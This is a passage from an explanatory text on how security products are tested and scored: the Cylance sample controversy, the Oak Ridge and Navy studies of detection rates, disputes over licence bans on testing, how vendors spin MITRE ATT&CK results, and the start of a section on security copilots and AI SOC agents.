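In autumn 2016 an engineer at a prospective customer tested several products on 48 files that Cylance had supplied as malware. Only Cylance's product flagged all of them. The engineer grew suspicious and examined the files more closely. The news site Ars Technica published the story in April 2017.

Seven of the files were harmless, though some reports say nine. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* explains that nine files were in doubt, but tests by the customer, Ars Technica and independent researchers found malware in two of them. SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples* also gives seven.

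SecurityWeek called this a false positive rate of just over 14.5%, which understates the problem. That figure is the share of Cylance's alerts that were wrong, seven of 48, so the product's precision was 85%. Its false positive rate was 100%, because it flagged all seven harmless files. Counting those files as malware also penalised accurate rivals. A product that judged every file correctly would have flagged 41 of the 48, and the customer would have seen it score 85% to Cylance's 100%.

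Cylance admitted handing out broken files, "but only by accident". *The Truth on Broken Samples* (Cylance, 2017) says the company downloaded files that at least ten antivirus products already detected, then ran them through an automated packer to give each a new hash. Some of the files were already packed, and packing them again stopped them from running. Cylance said it had since begun checking that each file worked before sharing it.

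The explanation is technically plausible, and nothing published shows intent. Most of the harshest critics worked for competitors. Vikram Phatak, who ran the testing company NSS Labs, defended Cylance's approach and faulted only its execution. But this kind of accident favours a classifier that tends to flag packed files, and Cylance should have run the files before using them to win a sale.

### Was Cylance right about standard tests?

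Cylance argued that it had to make new files because standard tests reuse known malware. Vendors share samples, so by the time a file is used in a test, every large antivirus company may have a signature for it. The test then shows that a product has the signature, not how well it would have done on the day the file first appeared.

This is partly true. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Comparison of "Next-Generation" Security Products 2016* (2016) took 500 of its malicious files from a threat list that AMTSO maintains. AV-TEST's *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* says the files in its larger test set had been circulating for days and vendors "should have been aware of them". But the laboratories also tested with fresh files from live websites. An unnamed tester told SecurityWeek that most laboratories collect threats themselves, and that Cylance's disadvantage was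 "one of its own making" because its approach doesn't cover many real threats.

Cylance also complained that rivals earned credit for blocking a dangerous web address without examining the file. This objection is fair if the aim is to compare classifiers, since the same file could arrive on a USB stick. It is weaker for a buyer, who is just as safe if the file never arrives.

The published results for Cylance's product show how much the test conditions mattered. They include AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Product Comparative Real-World Protection Test* (2016), which the two laboratories paid for themselves, and an AV-TEST study that Cylance announced in February 2017.

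| Test | Who arranged or announced it | Conditions | Cylance | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, February 2016 | The laboratories | 110 live threats, all products online | 92% | Kaspersky 98% |
| MRG Effitas, June 2016 | Sophos | Live malware only minutes old | 91% | Sophos 97% |
| Skipper's figure, 2016 | Cylance | 3,700 files, full criteria unpublished | 99.7% | – |
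| AV-TEST, February 2017 | Cylance | New malware stopped before it ran, with scenarios for late updates and no internet | over 97% | average of five 42% |

Cylance's rate stayed between 91% and 99.7%, while its rivals' rates varied far more. Kaspersky and Sophos scored 98% and 97% in 2016, but in 2017 both were among the five products that averaged 42%. Those products relied on updates, cloud lookups and watching programs as they ran, which the 2017 study did not fully account for. The study supports Cylance's claim that its classifier worked without these methods, but it is a poor guide to how the products compared on an ordinary connected computer.

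The February 2016 test is the best evidence on that question, although the six-point gap is only about seven files. The same laboratories also tried 40 attacks that exploited flaws in other software. Cylance stopped 29 of them and Kaspersky stopped 39. A miss rate of 8% means eight times as many infections as the advertised 1%.

Cylance's remedy was worse than the problem, because its homemade samples were old malware in new packaging, which is only one kind of novelty. Its classifier also counted packing as a sign of malware, so a test set with packed malicious files but no packed harmless ones couldn't show whether the product was detecting malware or just packing. The seven broken files suggest that it was partly just detecting packing. Cylance's standing advice, "Test for yourselves", didn't solve this either. John Shaw of Sophos told SecurityWeek that a meaningful, realistic test is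 "close to impossible" for a single customer.

A better way to test prediction is to freeze an old version of a product and expose it to later attacks. The British laboratory SE Labs did this in its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), which Cylance paid for. A model from May 2015, kept offline and never updated, stopped 43 of 45 malicious files that first appeared 11 to 33 months after it was built. The threats included WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. A signature list from May 2015 could not have contained any of these files.

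SE Labs collected the files itself, confirmed that they worked and checked the model's date from its digital signature. But the test used only 45 files, five variants of each of nine famous threats, and some variants first appeared in the same month. SE Labs tested no rival product and used only 50 harmless applications and 50 websites to measure false alarms. The test shows that a classifier can recognise malware that appears two years after it was built, which is remarkable, but not how often it does so across all malware.

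Despite the advantage, Cylance's consumer antivirus sometimes scored poorly in ordinary tests. AV-TEST gave it 4.5 out of 6 for protection in June 2020 and 2.5 in both August and October.

### The first Oak Ridge study

Bridges and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory began their 2022 study because an organisation asked for help choosing a product. They met 22 sales and technical representatives of popular vendors and picked four products. Two ran on endpoints, one using only signatures and the other only machine learning. The other two monitored network traffic and used machine learning. One of these examined files without running them (static analysis), while the other ran each file in an isolated environment and observed its behaviour (dynamic analysis).

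The 2,554 malicious files included 403 new programs that the team had kept off the internet, so no vendor could have seen them. Another 199 were polyglots, files that are valid as two types at once, such as a picture that is also a Java program. These are the detection rates that Bridges and colleagues measured:

| Malicious files | Endpoint, signatures | Endpoint, machine learning | Network, static | Network, dynamic |
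|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows programs (400) | 51% | 86% | 69% | 64% |
| 64-bit Windows programs (400) | 23% | 78% | 83% | 76% |
| Office documents (400) | 78% | 0% | 87% | 74% |
| PDFs (400) | 51% | 0% | 51% | 57% |
| Java archives (325) | 9% | 0% | 25% | 21% |
| Zero-day programs (403) | 3% | 49% | 40% | 55% |
| Polyglots (199) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All, including 27 imitating advanced attackers | 34% | 34% | 55% | 54% |

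The two endpoint products have the same overall rate for different reasons. The signature product caught a fair share of several file types but hardly any new files. The machine-learning product caught about half of the new programs but no documents. On the 800 ordinary Windows programs alone, it would have scored 82%. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but the product would do little for a customer who received mostly PDFs.

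Detection also depended on how a file arrived. The researchers sent the same 200 malicious files across the network by several routes. The dynamic product caught 180 sent as email attachments and 145 sent as web downloads, but none sent by three other routes, including transfers between machines inside the network.

Using two products together helped. The two endpoint products combined caught 57% of the malicious files, and all four products caught 67%.

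Precision ranged from 96% to 100%, which the researchers called nearly perfect, but 72% of the test files were malicious, compared with the 1.16% they estimated for ordinary use. The endpoint machine-learning product wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless files. If only 1.16% of files were malicious, its precision would fall from 97% to about 12%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the team deliberately included harmless programs that are easy to mistake for malware. The signature product raised no false alarms.

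### The Navy's test of eight tools

The US Navy then funded a much larger experiment as a prize competition. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested eight tools on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Four vendors entered endpoint products that used machine learning. The researchers added two signature-based products, a dynamic network detector and a stand-alone classification algorithm.

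For each of the 800,000 trials, they started a fresh virtual machine with the tool installed, delivered one file and waited about 90 seconds to see whether the tool flagged it. Then they opened the file and waited again. Precision on this evenly split collection was about 99% or higher for every tool. Recall was much lower:

| Tool | All malicious files | Publicly known programs | Zero-day programs |
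|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning 1 | 45% | 81% | 46% |
| Machine learning 2 | 47% | 88% | 40% |
| Machine learning 3 | 51% | 60% | 38% |
| Machine learning 4 | 46% | 71% | 28% |
| Machine learning, network | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Machine learning, algorithm only | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| Signatures 1 | 49% | 68% | 4% |
| Signatures 2 | 65% | 77% | 4% |

The machine-learning tools caught between 7 and 15 times as many previously unseen programs as the signature tools did. Better detection of such programs is the central promise of next-generation antivirus. The products delivered it in a test that no vendor controlled, so people who dismissed them as old antivirus with a new label were wrong.

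The advertised numbers were also wrong, at least for products of this type. Cylance had told reviewers to expect 99%, but the best tool caught 60% of the zero-day programs and the best endpoint product caught 46%. About 23% of the zero-day programs escaped all eight tools. Three of the four machine-learning endpoint products caught only 45% to 47% of all the malware tested, less than either signature product.

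The two Oak Ridge studies are not fully independent, because the Navy experiment took its roughly 1,000 zero-day programs from the earlier project. Researchers had made these files, and real attackers' new files may be easier or harder to catch. The team also did not verify that the files labelled malicious were malicious or ran properly. A tool that did not flag a harmless or broken file would have lost marks for it, as Cylance's rivals did with the 48 samples. Testing offline also prevented the cloud lookups that many products rely on.

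### How the cost model ranks the products

Recall, false alarms and speed may each favour a different product, so the researchers converted them into money. In the 2022 study, a missed malicious file costs $2,000 in damage. A false alarm costs $70 for an analyst's time. A correct alert costs $350 for investigation and repair, plus the damage done before the alert arrives. After t minutes, that damage is

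damage = $2,000 × 2^(−(15 ÷ t)²)

so it starts near zero, reaches $1,000 after 15 minutes and then levels off towards $2,000. The dynamic product took about 17 minutes on average, by which time the damage was already near $1,200. The model then applies each product's average costs to 125,000 files a year, 1.16% of them malicious, and adds licences and upkeep.

The signature product cost the least, at $2.10 million for the first year, compared with $2.39 million for the endpoint machine-learning product and $2.94 million for having no detector. Since the two endpoint products had almost the same recall, most of the difference between them came from the machine-learning product's false alarms, which cost about $256,000.

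This ranking assumes that a new malicious file does no more damage than an old one. If new files come from skilled attackers who steal designs or shut down factories, missing one may cost far more than $2,000. The researchers found that machine learning saves money if more than a couple of percent of malicious files are new or otherwise hard to detect and each one missed does much more damage.

The Navy study used lower prices and modelled a single computer. Signature products ranked both first and last. The cheapest caught 65% of malware within seconds. The most expensive had respectable recall but didn't analyse files until they ran, so the damage had begun before it raised an alert. When 1% of malware was new, or about six files a year, machine-learning products began to beat both signature products only after the maximum damage from each new file rose from $1,000 to about $35,500.

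The researchers warned that the totals were a worst case and that attack damage is hard to estimate. A vendor of either kind could therefore choose a plausible damage figure that showed its own product to be the better buy.

### Why AV-TEST reported 99.8%

AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2022) covered 20 products in March and April 2022. Seventeen received the full 6 points for protection, and the other three received 5.5. AV-TEST put the industry's average detection of zero-day files at 99.8%. Bridges and colleagues contrasted this with their own results and suspected that the commercial tests were too easy to reveal differences between products.

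Part of the gap comes from the meaning of "zero-day". AV-TEST uses the term for new malware that is already attacking people on the internet, which vendors may have learned about hours earlier. The Oak Ridge files had never been online. AV-TEST also lets products update themselves, query the cloud and use every layer of protection. AV-TEST's *F-Secure SAFE 18* (2022), which covers a home-user round from the same two months, shows that the zero-day test included threats from the web and email, so a product could succeed by blocking a malicious website.

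The choice of files can't explain the whole gap, because even on publicly known Windows programs, the best endpoint product in the Navy study caught only 88%. The rest must come from the missing cloud connection and extra layers, from mislabelled or broken files in the Oak Ridge collection, or from differences between the products, and the studies don't separate these causes.

Both results can be right because they apply to different situations. AV-TEST's figure is the better guide to how well antivirus protects a connected, updated office computer from the malware now in circulation. The Oak Ridge figures are more relevant to an organisation whose machines are offline or whose attackers write new malware for each target. A vendor that quotes 99.8% as its chance of stopping such attackers is misusing the number.

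Recent commercial rounds look much the same. AV-TEST used over 20,000 malicious files in *17 endpoint security packages for Windows 11 put to the test* (2025) and called many products' detection results "flawless". Seven products had perfect detection scores in its *Endurance test of 15 security solutions for corporate users* (2025), which ran from March to August of that year. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 16 products between March and June 2026. Three of them each stopped 99.8% of 400 live threats, missing about one, according to JStories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*. At that level, one more missed threat can move a product down the ranking. AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026) again allowed updates and cloud lookups. These rounds don't show whether recall on never-seen files has risen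 since the Navy study.

The Oak Ridge tests found large differences between products, but buyers could not use the results to choose one. Vendors in the 2022 study had supplied licences on condition that the researchers keep them anonymous, and the Navy competition had a similar rule. One endpoint product in the Navy study caught 79% of malicious Windows programs but none of the 3,977 malicious PDFs, while another caught 92% of the PDFs. The published tables call them "Tool 1" and "Baseline 2", so a law firm that receives hundreds of PDFs a day could not tell which product was which.

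## Who may test a security product: licence bans, lawsuits and the MITRE evaluations

Vendors could keep their names out of the Oak Ridge results because they controlled access to their products. Software companies usually license a program instead of selling it, which lets them attach conditions to its use. Some have used those conditions to control who may test a product or publish the results. Courts in New York and Delaware refused to help them, but neither settled whether a vendor may ban testing. One of the disputed tests turned out to be wrong.

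### The Network Associates licence

In 1999 the American magazine *Network World* compared six firewalls. One was Gauntlet, made by Network Associates, which also sold McAfee antivirus. The company disliked the review and demanded a "correction/retraction" (Dyck, 2002, *State Standing Up for Users*). The company based its demand on a notice that appeared on its disks and download page.

FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) reproduces the notice. According to the notice, installing the software meant accepting the licence in the box. Its "other rules and regulations" barred customers from publishing a review, or disclosing the result of any benchmark test (a standard measurement of performance), without Network Associates' prior consent.

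New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates in February 2002, and Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state on 14 January 2003. Shafer found the notice deceptive in context because the words "rules and regulations" suggested that some law prohibited reviews, though none did. The licence in the box was also, by its own terms, the "entire agreement" with the customer, and it contained no ban on reviews. Shafer barred the company from selling software with the notice and ordered it to count the copies it had already sold so that the court could set a penalty. The company said it would appeal.

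The ruling was a narrower victory than Bowman (2003) suggested in *Court*, a report for the news site CNET that called it a victory for free speech and product reviewers. The state had argued that any ban on reviews was illegal, but FindLaw's lawyers noted that the court stopped short of saying so. A vendor that put a plainly worded ban inside the licence might have won. Commentators disagreed about this at the time. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, took the court to mean that the clause was unenforceable, but acknowledged that the court had not explained why. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) said the reason was that the notice was separate from the licence.

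Network Associates was reasonably concerned that reviewers might test an old version and mislead readers about the current one. Its replacement notice asked testers to check with the company that they had the right version, and warned that results for outdated versions might not apply to newer ones. The notice addressed that concern without giving the company a veto, so the original ban went much further than its stated purpose required.

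A ban can also discourage testing even if no one goes to court. Princeton CITP called similar clauses in database licences a "major impediment" to database research. Several researchers had considered challenging them, but none had.

Lawmakers have since given some protection to people who assess products. A 2002 amendment to a model law on software contracts protected public discussion by an "end-user licensee". However, only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law, and critics doubted that the phrase covered a magazine. In 2016 Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms that stop customers from assessing a product's performance if those terms are in a standard contract that the customer cannot negotiate. The act may therefore not protect a large company that negotiates its own terms.

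### CrowdStrike tries to stop a report

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, sold private tests to vendors and published comparisons. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired it to test Falcon, its endpoint product, in private. CrowdStrike complained that the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype and Adobe's software as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS ran more tests, and while the two companies were discussing a third round, it told CrowdStrike that it also planned a public test.

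CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS obtained Falcon through a reseller, Constellation. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving outsiders access to the product and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of it.

On 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at the RSA Conference, a large industry gathering, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop it. The court refused within days. Its reasons appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*:

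- The private agreement prevented NSS from using confidential information in a public test, but the court was not convinced that NSS had done so.
- NSS said it had never clicked to accept CrowdStrike's standard terms. If Constellation had broken its contract by sharing the software, the breach was in the past and no order could prevent it.
- Falcon's detection methods were trade secrets, but NSS had done "black box" testing, in which the tester attacks a product and records its response without examining how it works inside. The report revealed no secrets.
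- CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public. A delay would hurt NSS more, because buyers lose interest in tests of old products.

The court also said the public had "a very real interest" in information about products, citing the Consumer Review Fairness Act. But it was deciding an emergency request without full evidence. It did not rule that anyone may get a product from a reseller and test it, and it never decided whether CrowdStrike could enforce its ban on competitive analysis.

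NSS published the report, which ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. Cylance came third and issued a press release about its "Recommended" rating.

The court had hoped for an open argument, but this did not fully happen. CrowdStrike's lawsuit continued, and NSS's chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told CyberScoop that it had the effect of "keeping us from debating the facts publicly".

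### The antitrust suit and the retraction

In September 2018 NSS sued the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with AMTSO, the industry's standards body for antivirus testing, accusing them of conspiring to keep it from testing the vendors' products. According to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS said the vendors used restrictive licences so that it could not legally buy their products for public tests. It also objected to AMTSO's draft standard, which would have required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test the products, and compared this to handing out the answers before an exam.

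CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization that obtains products through fraudulent means". The pay-to-play accusation doesn't fit the Falcon test well, since the report said NSS had included the product free of charge. But NSS did sell services to some of the companies it graded.

In May 2019 NSS and CrowdStrike settled their legal disputes on confidential terms, and NSS retracted its Falcon results. In a statement quoted in SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*, NSS said the testing was incomplete and Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". NSS apologised for publishing inaccurate results.

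NSS made this statement to end a lawsuit and may have needed to stop paying lawyers, so it is weaker evidence than a statement made freely. But the fault NSS admitted is specific and serious, and much like the one Sophos had accused Cylance of arranging in sales demonstrations, so CrowdStrike seems to have had good reason to object. In 2017 the court called the results "likely true", though it had no practical way to check them. The correction came more than two years later, too late to help anyone who had used the report to choose a product.

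That doesn't mean the court should have blocked publication. If a vendor could stop a report by disputing its methods, it could stop accurate reports as easily as faulty ones, and the court could not tell whether this one was accurate.

The case against the remaining defendants depended partly on who controlled AMTSO. American courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some agreements, including certain group boycotts, without doing so. AMTSO claimed an exemption under a 2004 law that shields standards bodies from this stricter treatment if their procedures balance the interests of different groups.

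In June 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the exemption it claimed. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department warned that a rule requiring 70% of votes achieves little if one group holds an overwhelming majority. For example, 40 vendors in a body of 50 members would have 80% of the votes and could pass a standard that all ten testers opposed. The department argued that AMTSO should have to prove its claim to the exemption, but did not say that AMTSO had broken the law.

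In August a judge in California dismissed NSS's claims because NSS had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, and its complaint did not show that ESET or AMTSO had taken part. Symantec had not contested that last point in its motion to dismiss. The judge allowed NSS to amend the complaint, but NSS dropped the case, so no court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott. NSS said that AMTSO had meanwhile become "more fair and balanced", while an AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

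Each side was right about part of the dispute over advance notice. A vendor that knows which attacks are coming can tune its product to catch them, as NSS feared. But inspecting the settings beforehand lets the vendor point out any blocking functions left off. A tester can allow this inspection while keeping the attacks secret.

Comparative tests have continued with AMTSO's involvement. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists, under an AMTSO test number, a test by SE Labs, a British laboratory, of products from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, ESET and others.

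### How a MITRE evaluation works

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, invites vendors to submit products and publishes what each product detected, without ranking them. Its evaluations began in 2018, according to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024). The evaluations mainly cover endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on laptops and servers and raise alerts about signs of an intruder.

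Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares and runs a round of evaluations. Analysts choose a real group of attackers and reconstruct its methods from public reports and samples of its malware. Other staff build a network for an imaginary victim, write tools like the group's, and plan a complete break-in. A third team works out which traces each step should leave. MITRE then carries out the attack against each vendor's product and records how the product responded at every step.

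Suppose that in one step the attacker copies stored passwords from a computer's memory. MITRE's staff could record any of these results:

- **None:** the product raised no alert and gave no usable record of the step.
- **Telemetry:** the product logged the activity, but raised no alert.
- **General:** it raised an alert such as "suspicious activity", with little detail.
- **Tactic:** it identified the attacker's aim, here stealing passwords.
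- **Technique:** it identified the method, here reading them from memory.

The exact labels vary between rounds. Trellix, a vendor, explains the last three as MITRE used them in 2022. "Analytic coverage" is the share of steps that produced any of those three kinds of alert. MITRE also notes when an alert arrived late or the vendor had to change the product's configuration to produce it.

Before an evaluation, MITRE announces the type of attacker and gives vendors a list of techniques that might appear. Lex Crumpton, who works on the evaluations at MITRE, said vendors don't know which of those techniques the testers will choose. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) still calls the evaluation "a kind of open-book test", since vendors can prepare for the named attacker and adjust their tools along the way. The results therefore show how well a prepared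 vendor can detect a known opponent, and a SOC should expect weaker detection when an intruder is unannounced.

These percentages, like the coverage of SIEM rules, do not measure recall. A product may detect 99 of 100 steps in a test that included only one or two attacks, and a product that misses a quarter of the steps may still alert the SOC in time to remove the intruder.

### How several vendors can all claim to have won

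MITRE publishes no overall score, so each vendor calculates its own. These hypothetical results for three products over 100 steps show how much choice vendors have.

| Result | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique alert | 80 | 97 | 90 |
| Tactic or general alert | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Logged without an alert | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Visibility** (logged or alerted) | 100% | 97% | 100% |
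| **Analytic coverage** (any alert) | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| **Technique coverage** | 80% | 97% | 90% |

Product A's vendor can advertise "100% visibility", product C's can advertise "100% analytic coverage", and product B's can say it identified the most techniques. All three claims are true, but a SOC using product A would get no alert for 12 of the steps and would find them only if an analyst searched the logs.

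In 2022 SentinelOne reported 108 detections out of 109, which it presented as 99% analytic coverage. TechSpective (2022) credited Cybereason with "the best results in the history" of the MITRE evaluations. The same article warned readers about vendors' "marketing spin" and invited them to a webinar hosted by Cybereason.

Three vendors claimed 100% in the 2023 round. Palo Alto Networks was the only one to claim a perfect score, and in a later statement on the evaluations it specified that this meant "100% technique-level detections", without delays or configuration changes. CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% coverage, but Techzine explains that they counted every detection as sufficient, including steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. A buyer who saw only the three headlines could not have known that Palo Alto Networks was using a much stricter measure.

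MITRE's data did show differences between the products. Techzine put the average detection score at 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, with about 30 participants each time. Buyers could learn a lot by reading the results step by step, but most relied on summaries, many of which the vendors wrote.

### The 2024 round counts false alarms

None of these percentages accounts for false alarms, so a product that raised an alert on everything would have perfect analytic coverage but be useless to a SOC. In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to the test and began recording how many alerts each product raised.

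About two-thirds of the 19 participants detected fewer than half of the steps, according to Techzine. William Booth, who then ran the evaluations at MITRE, said some products had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates". Taken literally, his statement means that these products were more likely to raise an alert on harmless activity than on an attack, so an alert from one of them would be evidence against an attack.

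Some vendors adapted to the test in ways that would have made their products worse in ordinary use. Techzine describes settings that turned background noise into alerts, which raised the chance of detecting each step but would have overwhelmed a real SOC. It also criticises MITRE's design because success at some steps depended on an earlier one, so one missed alert could count as two failures. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told readers not to trust any vendor that claimed 100%. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Mellen's view that such a vendor was probably showing only flattering parts of the results, using unrealistic settings, or treating a learning exercise as a competition.

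### Three large vendors leave in 2025

Only 11 vendors took part in the 2025 MITRE evaluations. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn, although Microsoft had used its results in advertising as recently as December 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that the three companies gave similar reasons. Microsoft wanted to focus on its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) praised the evaluations but said it was putting its engineers on other work. Palo Alto Networks wanted to "accelerate critical platform innovations", and pointed to good results in tests by SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

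Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part required a lot of staff time. He accepted some of the blame, saying that MITRE had perhaps gone too far in trying to make the test harder every year and that its annual forum for planning the test with vendors had lapsed. A manager at ManageEngine, a vendor preparing to join, added that the new alert counts and cloud attacks created extra work.

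Critics thought the evaluations had become a publicity exercise. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike who had previously worked at Microsoft, called them "vendor theater". If so, the vendors had contributed to this with their claims of 100%. A less flattering explanation for the withdrawals is that a company that has advertised a perfect result can't improve on it and may do worse in a harder test. It is unclear from the published statements how much that mattered. Missing one round doesn't prove that a vendor is avoiding scrutiny. CrowdStrike, for example, missed the 2024 round and returned in 2025.

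In 2025, MITRE imitated attacks by Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff into giving up access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. The test included an attack on cloud services for the first time, and it also covered devices with no security software installed. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Forrester praised the added realism but asked why some products still raised hundreds of alerts for one attack. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET grouped related events into a handful of alerts, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, many of low or medium priority. Forrester also said security staff struggled to interpret the results, partly because MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better.

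Several vendors again advertised 100% scores. Sophos claimed 100% detection, with the highest rating for 25 of 28 steps, or 89% at technique level. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection and 100% protection "with no false positives". Forrester's account supports the claim about false positives, since Forrester named only Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos as blocking harmless activity in a test that contained no attack. Sophos and CrowdStrike could both claim 100% detection, but their customers would have had very different numbers of alerts to read.

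Claims about the protection tests, which measured whether products blocked attacks, conflicted even more. *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate* (2026), a promotional article about a smaller security company, said that no vendor in the same round had blocked more than 31% of attacks. That figure appears to be the percentage of the attackers' individual actions that were blocked. In the cloud test, for example, the best products blocked one action out of 13. If blocking that action ended the attack, the product would score 7.7% when counting actions and 100% when counting whole attacks.

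MITRE dropped its test of protection against attacks on identity systems, which manage logins, because, as Forrester explains, it was too hard to distinguish the attacker's actions from legitimate administration. The article also wrongly presented the resulting blanks as evidence that vendors had no protection at all against these attacks. VectorCertain's own 100% score came from internal testing.

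Techzine argued that detection scores averaging almost 100% made the 2025 round look too easy, and noted that weaker participants had left. The attacks and scoring had also changed, so the rise in scores since 2024 does not measure how much the products improved.

### The 2026 round and a rival test

MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council in February to support the long-term future of the ATT&CK programme. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) then advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for that year's evaluation. These changes address the main complaint about earlier rounds, that vendors chose their own measures. At least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it would take part. MITRE had apparently published no results from the 2026 enterprise round by early December, so it was too soon to say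 whether the changes had worked or whether the three large vendors had returned.

Some vendors had meanwhile joined a competing six-month test called PIVOT, which SE Labs launched in September 2026. Participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs staff imitate known attackers from the first break-in to the last step, and record whether a product noticed the attack, stopped it before serious harm, or noticed it and let it continue. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence.

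### Funding, access, publication and scoring

SE Labs also accepts commissions from vendors, as it did from Cylance in 2018, so PIVOT's readers will need to know who paid for it. Charging buyers instead doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the tester also sells to vendors. NSS charged buyers $2,500 for its full 2017 comparison while selling private tests to vendors, so it had reasons to please both, and nothing published shows which influence was stronger.

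Testers have to choose between working with vendors and staying independent of them. MITRE works with vendors, which helps it run their products properly, but vendors can decline to take part, and participation fell by almost two-thirds in three years. After CrowdStrike refused, NSS got the product through a reseller and then tested it badly configured. A tester could avoid both problems by buying the product as an ordinary customer and giving the vendor a fixed period to check the settings, but no right to cancel the test.

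Even a well-run test can mislead if the tester publishes only the good results. In 2019 NSS hid the names of vendors that scored badly in its endpoint test, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) names the nine products that earned a certificate but not those that failed. If 20 products entered such a test and 11 failed, a buyer could not tell the 11 from products that never entered. Failing would then harm a vendor little more than staying away, and the vendor could keep trying until it passed. Private trials are useful for finding faults, and SE Labs piloted PIVOT privately with vendors including Cisco and Trend Micro. For a public comparison, the tester should list the participants before it has any results and report on all of them. This matters equally when AI companies give outside evaluators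 access to their models.

An official score would stop vendors from picking whichever count makes them look best, but it would also give them a single number to tune for. The vendors that turned background noise into alerts in 2024 were already tuning for a number. MITRE can discourage this by counting false alarms against a product in its score, so that a product that raises an alert on everything loses more points on harmless activity than it gains on the attack.

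## Security copilots and AI agents: trials run by the seller

When Microsoft began selling a security copilot, it supported its claims with randomised trials in which people worked with or without the product. It published the results, including some unflattering ones. Cylance's stage demonstrations and UEBA vendors' success stories had given buyers no comparable evidence. But Microsoft also designed the trials and chose the tasks.

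### From answering questions to closing alerts

A security copilot answers an analyst's plain-language requests in text, using the data the analyst is looking at. An analyst investigating suspected ransomware might ask Microsoft Security Copilot to summarise the alerts, explain what an obscure script does or suggest how to contain the attack.

An AI SOC agent starts from an alert and chooses its own searches. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an agent they built for the SOC of a large American university. It handles an alert about a suspicious internet address roughly as follows:

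1. It reads the alert and asks outside services whether the address is known to be malicious.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address at that time.
3. It looks up which device was using that machine's network address.
4. It finds out who owns the device.
5. It drafts a report with the evidence from each step.

Each search depends on the result of the one before. An analyst doing this by hand spends much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

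The university's agent can only read data, and an analyst makes the final decision. Some commercial agents make decisions themselves. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious and closes those it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. An analyst has a chance to notice a copilot's mistake, but if an agent mistakenly closes a report of a real attack, nobody may ever look at it again.

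### The Security Copilot trials

Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, report two trials they ran for Microsoft. In October 2023 they tested 149 novices, who needed no security expertise to take part. That winter they tested 147 professionals who worked through a staffing agency for Microsoft and other large companies. Everyone used Defender XDR, Microsoft's software for investigating attacks, and a randomly chosen half also had Copilot.

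The participants investigated two staged incidents, a ransomware attack and a fraud carried out through a hijacked email account. They had four tasks:

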